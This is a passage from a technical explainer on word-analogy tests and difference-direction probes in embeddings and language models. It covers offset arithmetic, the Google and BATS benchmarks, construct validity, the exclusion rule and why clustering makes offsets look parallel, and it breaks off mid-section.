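# What word analogy tests and difference-direction probes measure

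## Word vectors, activations and the claim under test

Word analogy tests and difference-direction probes are two methods for examining the vectors (lists of numbers) that neural networks use to represent language. In a word analogy test, an experimenter subtracts the vector for *man* from the vector for *king*, adds the vector for *woman*, and checks whether the result lies near the vector for *queen*. In a difference-direction probe, an experimenter subtracts a language model's vectors for one class of texts, such as false statements, from its vectors for another, such as true statements, and treats the difference as the direction of a concept. The analogy test dates from 2013, and many people took its results as evidence that word vectors encode relations as directions. The probes are now common in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally. With either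 method, a good result can have causes other than the relation or concept the experimenter had in mind.

### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a fixed vector that a training procedure assigns to a word, on the basis of the contexts in which the word occurs. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two such procedures, which became widely known through the software word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, trains a simple classifier to predict the words that surround a given word. The other, continuous bag-of-words, does the reverse and predicts a word from its surroundings. Neither procedure uses any information about what a capital city or a plural is. *Paris* and *Rome* end up with similar vectors because they occur among similar neighbours. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions (640 in one of the paper's comparisons),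 but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an invented vocabulary of four words:

| Country | Vector | Capital | Vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | (4, 0, 1) | Paris | (4, 0, 3) |
| China | (0, 4, 1) | Beijing | (1, 4, 3) |

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For *France* and *Paris* it is 4×4 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 19. This number grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement in direction, so researchers usually divide it by the two lengths, where the length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The result is the cosine similarity:

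cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *France* and *Paris* have lengths of about 4.12 and 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.92. For *France* and *China* it is 0.06.

An offset is the difference between the vectors of the two words in a pair. *Paris* minus *France* is (0, 0, 2), and *Beijing* minus *China* is (1, 0, 2). The cosine between these two offsets is 0.89, so they are nearly parallel.

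### The 2013 claim and its test

The claim is that a relation corresponds to a constant offset. The step from *France* to *Paris*, for example, should be roughly the same as the step from *China* to *Beijing*, or from any other country to its capital. An earlier paper by Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig had reported the *king* and *queen* example. Mikolov and colleagues then built a much larger test and designed their procedures to do well on it.

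If the offset is constant, an experimenter can take it from one pair and apply it to another. Write a and a* for the words of one pair, and b and b* for the words of a second pair that stands in the same relation. The claim then predicts that b + (a* − a) ≈ b*. The sum will hardly ever land exactly on a word, so the arithmetic analogy test takes the nearest word by cosine similarity. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, writes out the version in general use:

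answer = the word x, not among {a, a*, b}, with the highest cos(x, b + a* − a)

In the toy vocabulary, *China* + (*Paris* − *France*) is (0, 4, 3). Its cosine is 0.98 with *Beijing*, 0.92 with *China*, 0.36 with *Paris* and 0.15 with *France*, so *Beijing* is nearest even when the question words are allowed as answers. In real embeddings, the correct answer usually isn't nearest under that condition, and much of the method's success comes from the rule excluding a, a* and b as answers. Mikolov and colleagues mention this rule in a parenthesis.

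They score an answer as correct only if it is exactly the expected word. Synonyms count as mistakes, so they thought 100% accuracy was probably out of reach. Chance is a weak baseline for a method that starts from b and searches nearby. Random guessing would almost never succeed in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, so even a middling accuracy looks impressive by comparison.

### The Google set and BATS

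Most published scores come from two sets of questions, which *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) calls probably the best-known English benchmarks for analogy. Mikolov and colleagues made the first set at Google. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) found the Google set too narrow, so they assembled the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*.

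| Set | Type of relation | Number of relations | Example pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | semantic | 5 | Athens–Greece, Chicago–Illinois, brother–sister |
| Google | syntactic | 9 | great–greater, walking–walked, mouse–mice |
| BATS | inflection | 10 | student–students, follow–followed |
| BATS | derivation | 10 | life–lifeless, create–recreate |
| BATS | lexicographic (word meaning) | 10 | cat–feline, sofa–couch, up–down |
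| BATS | encyclopedic (facts about the world) | 10 | Athens–Greece, dog–bark, blood–red |

Each question in the Google set joins two word pairs from a list compiled by hand. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, yielded about 2,500 questions. The set has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions, spread very unevenly across 14 categories. Linzen counts 4,524 questions on "all capitals" and 506 on "common capitals", compared with 506 on gender. More than half of the semantic score therefore depends on the relation between a country and its capital.

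BATS has 50 pairs for every relation, so no relation dominates the average. Gladkova and colleagues give the total as 99,200 questions, or 2,480 per relation, though combining each pair with every other pair in both orders would make 50 × 49 = 2,450. For the inflection and derivation relations, they left out words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walk*. Where several answers are reasonable, they accept any of them, so both *mammal* and *canine* are correct as the category of *dog*.

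Accuracy depends heavily on the test set. Gladkova and colleagues trained vectors with GloVe, a method that fits embeddings to counts of how often words occur together, and obtained 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. The vectors did well on most inflectional relations, but only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%, and accuracy was low on most of the lexicographic ones. An accuracy of 80% therefore applies only to the relations tested and doesn't show that embeddings encode relations in general.

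Petersen and colleagues point out that anyone given *try* and *trying* can complete the pair for the invented verb *zoop* without knowing what *zoop* means. They see this as a limit on using such analogy questions to test human-like reasoning. It matters less for the claim about offsets, since the offset between singular and plural could be constant or not, regardless of whether forming the plural takes thought.

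### From word embeddings to activations

A language model also uses vectors, but most of them change with the text. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, as with a word embedding. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token using the other tokens in view. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token while processing a text. The activations for *bank* differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans, even though the word has only one word embedding.

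After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a prediction of the next token. For this it holds one further vector for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula, in which x is the text so far (such as "He is the"), y is a candidate for the next token (such as "king"), and emb(x) is the final activation:

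P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y))

The softmax raises e to the power of each dot product and divides by the sum over the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. One consequence is useful for anyone who studies offsets. The division cancels when two candidates are compared, which leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = emb(x) · (unemb(queen) − unemb(king))

The dot product of the final activation with the offset between two unembedding vectors is exactly the log odds of one word over the other. This doesn't hold in the middle layers, because later layers transform the activation before it reaches the output. Lee and colleagues object to papers that apply theoretical results about the last layer to earlier layers.

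A concept direction is a vector in activation space said to correspond to a concept such as truth or sentiment. Researchers often look for one in those middle layers, and often do so by subtracting the average activation of one class of texts from that of another. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues argue that it becomes testable only once someone has specified the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data. They cite an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The network and the games were the same, so the poor result with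 the original labels could easily have been misread as evidence that the network had no linear representation of the board.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The vectors encode the relation as a direction" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that **two classes of words lie apart**. In the toy vocabulary, every capital has 3 as its last coordinate and every country has 1, so that coordinate separates the classes perfectly. Separation is often measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases above a threshold against the share of negative cases above it, as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a score gives three true statements 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7,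 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be 1 even if the gap between the classes is tiny, and whatever the reason for the gap.

A stronger claim is that **matched pairs share an offset**. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, stress the difference. If capitals merely lie apart from countries, a step from *France* in the common direction leads towards capitals in general. For the vectors to encode *capital-of*, the step has to lead to *Paris*, or at least pass closer to *Paris* than to *Beijing*. The toy vocabulary shows that the weaker claim can hold without the stronger one. If we swap the vectors of *Paris* and *Beijing*, the last coordinate still separates capitals from countries with an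 AUROC of 1, but the offsets of the correct pairs become (−3, 4, 2) and (4, −4, 2), and their cosine drops from 0.89 to −0.74.

The last claim is that **a model uses the direction**, meaning that its output depends on where an activation lies along it. This claim doesn't apply to a list of word embeddings, which computes nothing. In a language model, an experimenter can test it by adding the direction to the activations, or removing it from them, and observing what happens to the output. A direction that perfectly separates two classes of text may still have no effect on what later layers compute.

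Lee and colleagues summarise a similar division in work by Kiho Park and colleagues: pairs of opposites may share a subspace, a linear classifier may measure the concept, and adding a vector may change it. Park and colleagues prove that these versions coincide under a suitably chosen inner product (a generalised dot product). Their proof covers only the last layer, so in earlier layers evidence for one version is not automatically evidence for another.

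### Construct validity

Whichever claim is being tested, the researcher has a number and wants to name the property it measures, such as "capital-of" or "truth". Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrate it with an imaginary test X, which correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. In the example, X also correlates with ratings of tenseness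 and with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation.

An AUROC for a "truth direction" is like that first coefficient. It measures how well a score predicts the labels of some set of statements, which is enough if prediction is the only goal. Calling the direction "truth" is a further claim, and it is open to the same kind of rival explanation.

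Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divided the evidence that such a step needs into two kinds. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same property. There would be convergent evidence for a truth direction if it also separated true from false statements on other subjects and in other formats, or if it matched a direction found by a quite different method. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of properties that should be unrelated. The score should not simply follow sentence length, word frequency or anything else that happened to differ between the true and false statements.

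A measure can pick up something real and still lack discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish its intended trait from other traits. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence whose subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each subtest correlated at .31 to .48 with the subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. The scores were not noise, but they gave no reason to believe that social intelligence is a separate ability. Part of the correlation between the two tests presumably came from the shared type of task, since any score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it.

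Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between attempts by maximally different ones. Recomputing a direction from another random half of the same texts and getting nearly the same vector shows reliability. But if all the true statements in the collection are shorter than the false ones, both halves will yield the same direction, and length will contaminate both. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even psychologists seldom carry out the checks that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that researchers learn little from replicable results when the measure is not valid.

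Cronbach and Meehl also warn that "high internal consistency may lower validity". Answers to a questionnaire can agree closely because they all reflect the same irrelevant habit, such as a tendency to answer "probably true" whatever the question. Similarly, fifty country–capital offsets may be parallel because of the relation between each country and its own capital, or only because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another.

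## How the analogy test scores an answer, and why similar pairs pass it

The arithmetic analogy test finds the word nearest to b + a* − a and never directly compares two offsets. The score of the correct answer therefore depends on how close together the words lie, often more than on whether the offsets agree.

### The three terms of a score

Write o_a for the offset a* − a, and o_b for b* − b. The score of the correct answer is the cosine between b + o_a and b*. If we leave aside the division by the two lengths, this is the dot product (b + o_a) · b*, which equals b · b* + o_a · b*. Since b* is the same as b + o_b, the last part splits once more. The result is the decomposition that Fournier and colleagues use:

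score of b* ∝ b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b* is the within-pair similarity, for example the closeness of *Beijing* to *China*. The example pair, *France* and *Paris*, doesn't affect it. The term o_a · o_b is large when the two offsets are parallel, and only this term bears directly on the claim that a relation is a constant offset. The remaining term, o_a · b, is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

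Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over all the questions of each BATS relation, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News text. Within-pair similarity was the largest term. The offset term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

A question can be answered correctly even when the offset term is zero. Three invented words have vectors of length 1: the start word b, the correct answer b*, and a distractor. The example pair has the offset o_a = (0, 0, 0.4). The correct pair's offset, (−0.1, 0.436, 0), is at right angles to o_a, so the two pairs have no direction in common. The sum b + o_a is (1, 0, 0.4), with a length of 1.077. In the table, x is the candidate.

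| Candidate x | Vector | b · x | o_a · (x − b) | Cosine with b + o_a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.928 |
| b* | (0.9, 0.436, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.836 |
| distractor | (0.5, 0, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.786 |

The distractor lies roughly in the direction of the offset from b, with a cosine of 0.87 between o_a and the step from b to the distractor. But it is too far from b to win, and the correct answer beats it purely by being close to b. The start word, b, scores higher still, so the test records a success only because the experimenter excludes b as an answer.

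### Sums, products and directions

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already rewritten the test in terms of similarities. They call the standard rule 3CosAdd. If all vectors have length 1, the word x that maximises cos(x, b + a* − a) is also the word that maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

On this reading, the method looks for a word that is similar to b and a* and dissimilar to a. One large similarity can outweigh the other two. For example, when Levy and Goldberg tested the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", their embeddings gave *Mosul*, another Iraqi city.

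| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosul | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Iraq | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 | 0.654 |

The paper gives the sums as 0.748 for *Mosul* and 0.655 for *Iraq*. *Iraq* scores better on both comparisons related to being a country, but only by about 0.02 and 0.01. *Mosul* scores 0.12 higher on similarity to *Baghdad*, which is enough to give it the higher sum.

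Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides instead of adding and subtracting, so that small similarities count for more:

cos(x, b) cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

With the raw cosines above, *Iraq* now scores 0.736 and *Mosul* 0.691. But according to a footnote, for embeddings they first rescale each cosine c to (c + 1)/2, because the formula needs non-negative numbers. After this rescaling, *Mosul* scores higher again, at about 0.87 to 0.83, so the example overstates the method's benefit. Over whole test sets, 3CosMul did improve accuracy by four or five points.

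A third rule, which Levy and Goldberg call PairDirection, uses only the direction of the offset. It returns the word x that maximises cos(x − b, a* − a), however far x is from b. Levy and Goldberg compared the rules on the Google set, on 8,000 grammatical questions from Microsoft (MSR), and on SemEval, where the task is to rank given word pairs by how well they fit a relation. The figures are for skip-gram embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

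| Rule | MSR | Google | SemEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3CosAdd | 54.0% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 3CosMul | 59.1% | 66.7% | 38.7% |
| PairDirection | 9.3% | 14.5% | 44.8% |

PairDirection does best when it is given related pairs, and its accuracy falls sharply when the answer could be any word in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg explain that searching in the *man*-to-*woman* direction from *king* will find feminine words, but not necessarily royal ones. PairDirection would also choose the distractor in the worked example. Most of 3CosAdd's accuracy on an open vocabulary therefore depends on requiring the answer to be close to the question words.

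The gap between the rules doesn't appear in every dataset. In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) built 61,250 analogies from a medical thesaurus and found that all three rules performed about equally well, often differing by only one or two correct answers. But accuracy was below 10% on most of their relations, so there was little room for a gap.

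Levy and Goldberg also looked at the wrong answers. When 3CosMul failed on verbs, it was over ten times more likely to return the right verb in the wrong form than the wrong verb in the right form. Closeness to b is enough to find the right verb, but the form has to come from the example pair. About 39% of the errors with embeddings were words wrongly returned at least ten times for the same relation. *Fresno*, for instance, was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states.

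The same paper applied these rules to vectors built without a neural network, in which each coordinate records how strongly a word is associated with one neighbouring word. With 3CosMul, these vectors scored 68.2% on the Google set, slightly higher than the embeddings. The regularity the test detects is therefore already present in counts of which words occur together.

### Baselines without the offset

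If closeness to b can produce correct answers, the obvious control is to leave out the offset and count how many answers are still correct. Linzen did this with the Google set. He compares the standard method, which he calls ADD (the same as 3CosAdd), with three simpler or deliberately wrong rules. Each returns the word nearest to some point, excluding a, a* and b.

| Rule | Nearest word to | What a correct answer shows |
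| --- | --- | --- |
| ADD | b + a* − a | the rule under test |
| ONLY-B | b | b* is the closest neighbour of b |
| IGNORE-A | b + a* | b* is similar to both b and a* |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | b − (a* − a) | b* is so close that even a step the wrong way finds it |

For plurals, ONLY-B was right 70% of the time. The word nearest to *banana* is usually *bananas*, so ONLY-B can find it without an example pair such as *cat* and *cats*. ADD-OPPOSITE was right 45% of the time. A constant offset from singular to plural can't explain this, because ADD-OPPOSITE subtracts that offset instead of adding it. In the worked example above, ADD-OPPOSITE would give b* the same score as ADD, 0.836. Linzen concludes that the plural questions may only measure whether a plural tends to lie close to its singular.

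Plurals are the extreme case. The baselines did poorly on adjectives and their superlatives, and ADD outperformed them in all 14 categories. Linzen repeated the comparison on three skip-gram embeddings, which differ mainly in how many neighbouring words on each side count as a word's context. The baseline figures below follow from the margins he reports.

| Context on each side | ADD | IGNORE-A | ONLY-B |
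| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 words | .53 | .12 | .11 |
| 5 words | .60 | .31 | .24 |
| 10 words | .58 | .32 | .25 |

On average, ONLY-B was less than half as accurate as ADD, which is good evidence that the offset contributes to ADD's accuracy. In the table, ranking the embeddings by their margin over the baselines also reverses their ranking by accuracy. The embedding with the narrowest context has the lowest accuracy but the largest margin, so it offers the most evidence of consistent offsets.

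Linzen also reversed each question, so that *debug* : *debugging* :: *scream* : ? becomes *debugging* : *debug* :: *screaming* : ?. If the step from verb to gerund is constant, the step back is constant too. In the decomposition, reversal changes the sign of both offsets, so o_a · o_b stays the same, as does b · b*, which doesn't depend on the order of the two words. The set of rival words around the landing point does change. Accuracy nonetheless fell by 11 points on average. It dropped from .69 to .17 for American cities and states, and from .90 to .53 for common capitals.

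For cities, the likely reason is that many of them belong to one state. *Illinois* is a reasonable guess from *Chicago*, but Illinois has many cities and only one counts as correct. This explanation doesn't apply to capitals, since each country in that category presumably has only one. Across the 14 categories, the change in ADD's accuracy correlated at .72 with the change in ONLY-B's. Much of the effect of reversal on ADD, which uses the offset, could thus be predicted from its effect on ONLY-B, which ignores the offset.

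### Accuracy and within-pair similarity

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) ran the test on BATS and sorted the questions by the cosine between b and b*. The table gives the accuracy of 3CosAdd for some of their bins.

| Similarity of b and b* | GloVe | word2vec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 12.1% | 1.9% |
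| 0.5 to 0.6 | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

The pattern was similar with 3CosMul and with a method that uses a learned classifier. Rogers and colleagues infer that analogy scores mostly reflect which relations happen to hold between close neighbours in a given embedding. No embedding could do well on every relation, because a word is related to other words in hundreds of ways, and those words can't all be its nearest neighbours.

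The correlation alone doesn't prove that similarity raises the scores, because the bins contain different relations. Inflected forms such as *student* and *students* fill the upper bins, and their offsets may well be more regular too. Fournier and colleagues found that relations with more similar pairs also had higher pairing consistency, a measure that compares correct pairs with shuffled ones.

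A smaller experiment by Rogers and colleagues avoids this difficulty by holding b and b* fixed. They asked for the answer to *marry* (*remarry*) ten times, each time with a different example of the prefix *re-*. Only *apply* : *reapply* gave the right answer. *Tell* : *retell* led to *betrothed*, *acquire* : *reacquire* to *fiancée*, *invest* : *reinvest* to *marries*, and *adjust* : *readjust* to *marrying*. The within-pair similarity of *marry* and *remarry* was the same every time, so the differences must come from the offsets, which evidently vary even for so simple a prefix. With *invest* : *reinvest*, *remarry* scored 0.57 and ranked below *marries* at 0.59, but with *apply* : *reapply* it ranked first with only 0.53. Whether an answer counts as correct therefore depends on how other words score, and the test doesn't measure the margin between them.

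### Why the question words come back

Linzen also ran the method without the exclusion rule, and the nearest word to b + a* − a was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Other embeddings show the same effect to varying degrees. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) tested the Google News vectors on the Google set. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) ran the same kind of test on vectors for whole sentences, including vectors made by averaging the activations of BERT, a language model from Google.

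| Source | Vectors and test | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nissim and colleagues | word2vec, Google set | 74% | 21% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec, BATS inflection | 69% | 10% |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe, all of BATS | 26% | 6% |
| Zhu and de Melo | BERT, sentence analogies | 65% | 15% |

Zhu and de Melo put word pairs into templates to make sentences such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". Two sentences that share all but one word will necessarily have similar vectors. Zhu and de Melo conjecture that the similarities to the two example sentences nearly cancel out, and that the method then just selects a sentence similar to b.

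The correct answer usually ranks close behind the question words. When Rogers and colleagues allowed question words, only 6% of the top answers were right, but the right word was among the top three in 34% of cases, compared with 39% under the exclusion rule. Newman-Griffis and colleagues therefore recommend measures based on rank, such as the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer. In the worked example, b* comes second to b, so it would score ½ instead of the 0 that accuracy gives, without excluding any words.

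Rogers and colleagues suggest that the test often returns b because the offset is too short to reach another word from b. Fournier and colleagues reply that this can't be the reason, because the offsets in a question are about equally long. If o_b is long enough to get from b to b*, then so is o_a, provided that it points the same way. On BATS, the offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are exactly 1 apart.

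Their argument continues with a quantity they call Δsim, the score of b* minus the score of b. For vectors of length 1 it is proportional to (b + o_a) · (b* − b), which multiplies out to

o_a · o_b − (1 − b · b*)

The bracket is the cosine distance between b and b*. The correct answer overtakes the start word only if the offset term is larger than this distance, and on BATS it was smaller on average. (Vectors of unequal length add another term, which was small.)

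If the two offsets have the same length, b* scores higher than b exactly when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5, whatever that length is, because the squared length of o_b is 2(1 − b · b*). In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between offsets of one relation, which Fournier and colleagues call offset concentration, was about 0.30 for inflectional relations and lower for the other types. The offsets point in somewhat similar directions, but on average not similar enough for b* to outscore b.

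In the worked example, the cosine between the offsets is 0. Tripling o_a to (0, 0, 1.2) leaves b* below b, at 0.576 against 0.640, and raises the distractor above both, to 0.985. In a real vocabulary, b comes first only if the offset also doesn't point towards any other word. So b can come first even when b + o_a isn't close to it, because the sum can land in an empty region where b is the nearest word.

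### Biased analogies

Many people outside the field know the analogy test from examples of prejudice, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" or a similar one pairing *computer programmer* with *homemaker*. Nissim and colleagues reran these questions on the Google News vectors with and without the exclusion rule.

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
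| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The unprejudiced answer to the first question is presumably *doctor*, but the usual software can't return it. It has to return another word, and the words near *doctor* and *woman* include *nurse* and *gynecologist*. A reader who sees only the final analogy can't tell that *doctor* was excluded.

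The right-hand column isn't evidence that the embeddings are unbiased either. The method usually returns one of the words in the question, whatever the question is, so we would expect *doctor* from a biased embedding too. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to detect bias, but they say plainly that embeddings contain human biases and that other methods are better at finding them.

The experimenter's other choices can matter as much. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a formula that amounts to PairDirection with a limit on the distance between the start word and the answer. With their limit of 1, the formula gave *nurse* as the female counterpart of *doctor* for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, *midwife* for 50,000, and *gynecologist* for 100,000 or more. With a limit of 0.8 and 10,000 words, it gave *doctors*.

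Nissim and colleagues also traced the analogies in three versions of a paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues. In the first version, Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the question and still found answers that seemed to confirm the prejudice they were looking for. Some answers in later versions came from far down the list. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce them with 3CosAdd, one ranked about 7,172nd on average.

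The exclusion rule can also make a fair question impossible to answer correctly. BATS asks for the colours of things, so *snow* : *white* :: *sugar* : ? has the answer *white*, which the rule forbids. Rogers and colleagues noticed the effect in their GloVe results. Accuracy generally rose with the similarity of a* and b*, to around 60% at similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, but was only 10% at similarities above 0.9, where the two are often the same word. This may also be why word2vec did no worse on the encyclopedic relations when Fournier and colleagues allowed question words as answers (20.3%, compared with 19.8% when they excluded them).

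### How much similarity a parallelogram needs

Some similarity within pairs is expected if analogies form parallelograms, which answers part of this criticism. If *Paris* is *France* plus a step that encodes only *capital-of*, everything else about *France* should carry over to *Paris*, so the two words should be similar. Fournier and colleagues accept this point and credit it to Levy and Goldberg. The failure of PairDirection supports it, because a direction alone leads from *king* to feminine words in general, and singling out *queen* also requires closeness to *king*. A test that removed within-pair similarity completely would therefore remove part of what makes a parallelogram.

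But similarity is at best one requirement of the parallelogram. It does not determine the direction from b to b*. In the worked example, the within-pair similarity is 0.9 even though the offsets are at right angles. The plural questions are the counterpart in real data, since ONLY-B answers most of them without using an offset.

Linzen grants, in the exclusion rule's defence, that a person doing the task would also rule out the question words. But he argues that a rule can be sensible for solving analogies and still undermine the inference from the score to the geometry of the space. For that inference, accuracy without exclusion is too strict a standard, because it requires offsets with a cosine above 0.5. Two unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space typically have a cosine close to 0, so an average of 0.30 could still reflect a real regularity. Fournier and colleagues also distinguish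 between a flawed test and a false claim.

The best evidence for the offset within the test itself is its margin over ONLY-B, which is 36 points in Linzen's embedding with five words of context. IGNORE-A, which adds a* and subtracts nothing, recovers 7 of those points, in effect by moving towards a word of the right kind. Also subtracting a could help in a similar way, by moving the search away from countries and towards capitals in general, so even a real margin doesn't necessarily mean that the offset leads to the right capital.

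## How clusters of words make offsets parallel

Offsets from countries to their capitals can be parallel merely because countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another. Any offset from the first region to the second then points in roughly the same direction, including the one from *France* to *Beijing*. A researcher who finds parallel offsets therefore has to check whether mismatched pairs also have parallel offsets.

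### The gap between two groups

*Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* appear in similar contexts, so they should form one group, and *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish* should form another. But Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, sees no reason why *Danish* should lie in the same position relative to *Dane* as *French* does to *Frenchman*. In the extreme case, the offset from *Danish* to *Dane* could be most similar to the mismatched offsets from *French* to *Spaniard* and from *Spanish* to *Frenchman*. A test of similarity within the groups would not detect this, because swapping the vectors of two words in a group leaves the group's average cosine similarity unchanged.

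Swapping *Paris* and *Beijing* in the toy vocabulary from the first section gave offsets that were far from parallel, with a cosine of −0.74, because the gap between countries and capitals was small compared with the distance between *France* and *China*. If we move both capitals ten units further away by changing their last coordinate from 3 to 13, the step from *France* to *Beijing* becomes (−3, 4, 12) and the step from *China* to *Paris* becomes (4, −4, 12). Their cosine is now 0.67, although the pairs are still mismatched.

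The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let μ_A be the average vector of the first words (countries) and μ_B the average vector of the second words (capitals). Every country is then μ_A + u and every capital μ_B + v, where u and v are the deviations of the individual words from their group averages. If δ = μ_B − μ_A is the gap between the groups, the offset of a pair is

o = δ + (v − u)

All offsets contain the same δ, whichever capital goes with whichever country. The dot product of the offsets of two pairs is

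o₁ · o₂ = ‖δ‖² + δ · (v₁ − u₁) + δ · (v₂ − u₂) + (v₁ − u₁) · (v₂ − u₂)

Deviations average out to zero, so the two middle terms disappear on average. The last term does too if the deviations in one pair are independent of those in the other. That leaves ‖δ‖². The average squared length of an offset is ‖δ‖² + E‖v − u‖², where E stands for the average over pairs, and so

typical cosine ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + E‖v − u‖²)

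This approximation treats different pairs as independent. It also divides one average by another instead of averaging the cosines, which introduces little error as long as the offsets have similar lengths.

Matching affects the formula only through the deviations, because

E‖v − u‖² = E‖u‖² + E‖v‖² − 2E[u · v]

For an illustration with invented numbers, let ‖δ‖² be 1, and let u and v each have a variance (average squared length) of 2.

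| Pairs | E[u · v] | E‖v − u‖² | Typical cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shuffled | 0 | 4 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| matched, deviations half shared | 1 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| matched, deviations identical | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two random directions in 300 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.06. The shuffled pairs' cosine of 0.20 looks high by comparison, even though shuffling made the pairs wrong. In this example, using the correct pairs raises the cosine by only 0.13.

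### Parallel lines in pictures

Papers on word embeddings often include a picture in which lines from countries to their capitals run side by side. Researchers usually draw these pictures with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the vectors onto the plane in which they vary most. Schluter objects that such a picture is easy to produce whenever the two sets of words form separate groups. The gap between the groups then accounts for much of the variation, so the plane runs through both groups and every line crosses from one to the other.

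If the deviations in the illustration spread evenly over 100 dimensions, a plane that contains δ keeps only two of those dimensions. This reduces E‖v − u‖² for shuffled pairs from 4 to 0.08. By the formula, their typical cosine rises from 0.20 in the full space to about 0.93 in the plane. PCA projects onto the directions with the most variation, so a real PCA plot would keep somewhat more of the deviations, but it would still discard most of them.

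Schluter writes that PCA can also hide a real regularity, because when the researcher applies it to the whole vocabulary, the plane may be almost perpendicular to the offsets. A simple way to check a published picture would be to redraw it with the lines joining the wrong pairs.

### Two scores for offsets

Fournier and colleagues argue that a cosine between offsets means little until we know what cosine to expect from wrongly paired words. They propose one score for how parallel the offsets are and another for how much more parallel they are with the correct pairs than with wrong ones.

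Computing the offset concentration score means dividing each offset by its own length and averaging the dot products between different offsets:

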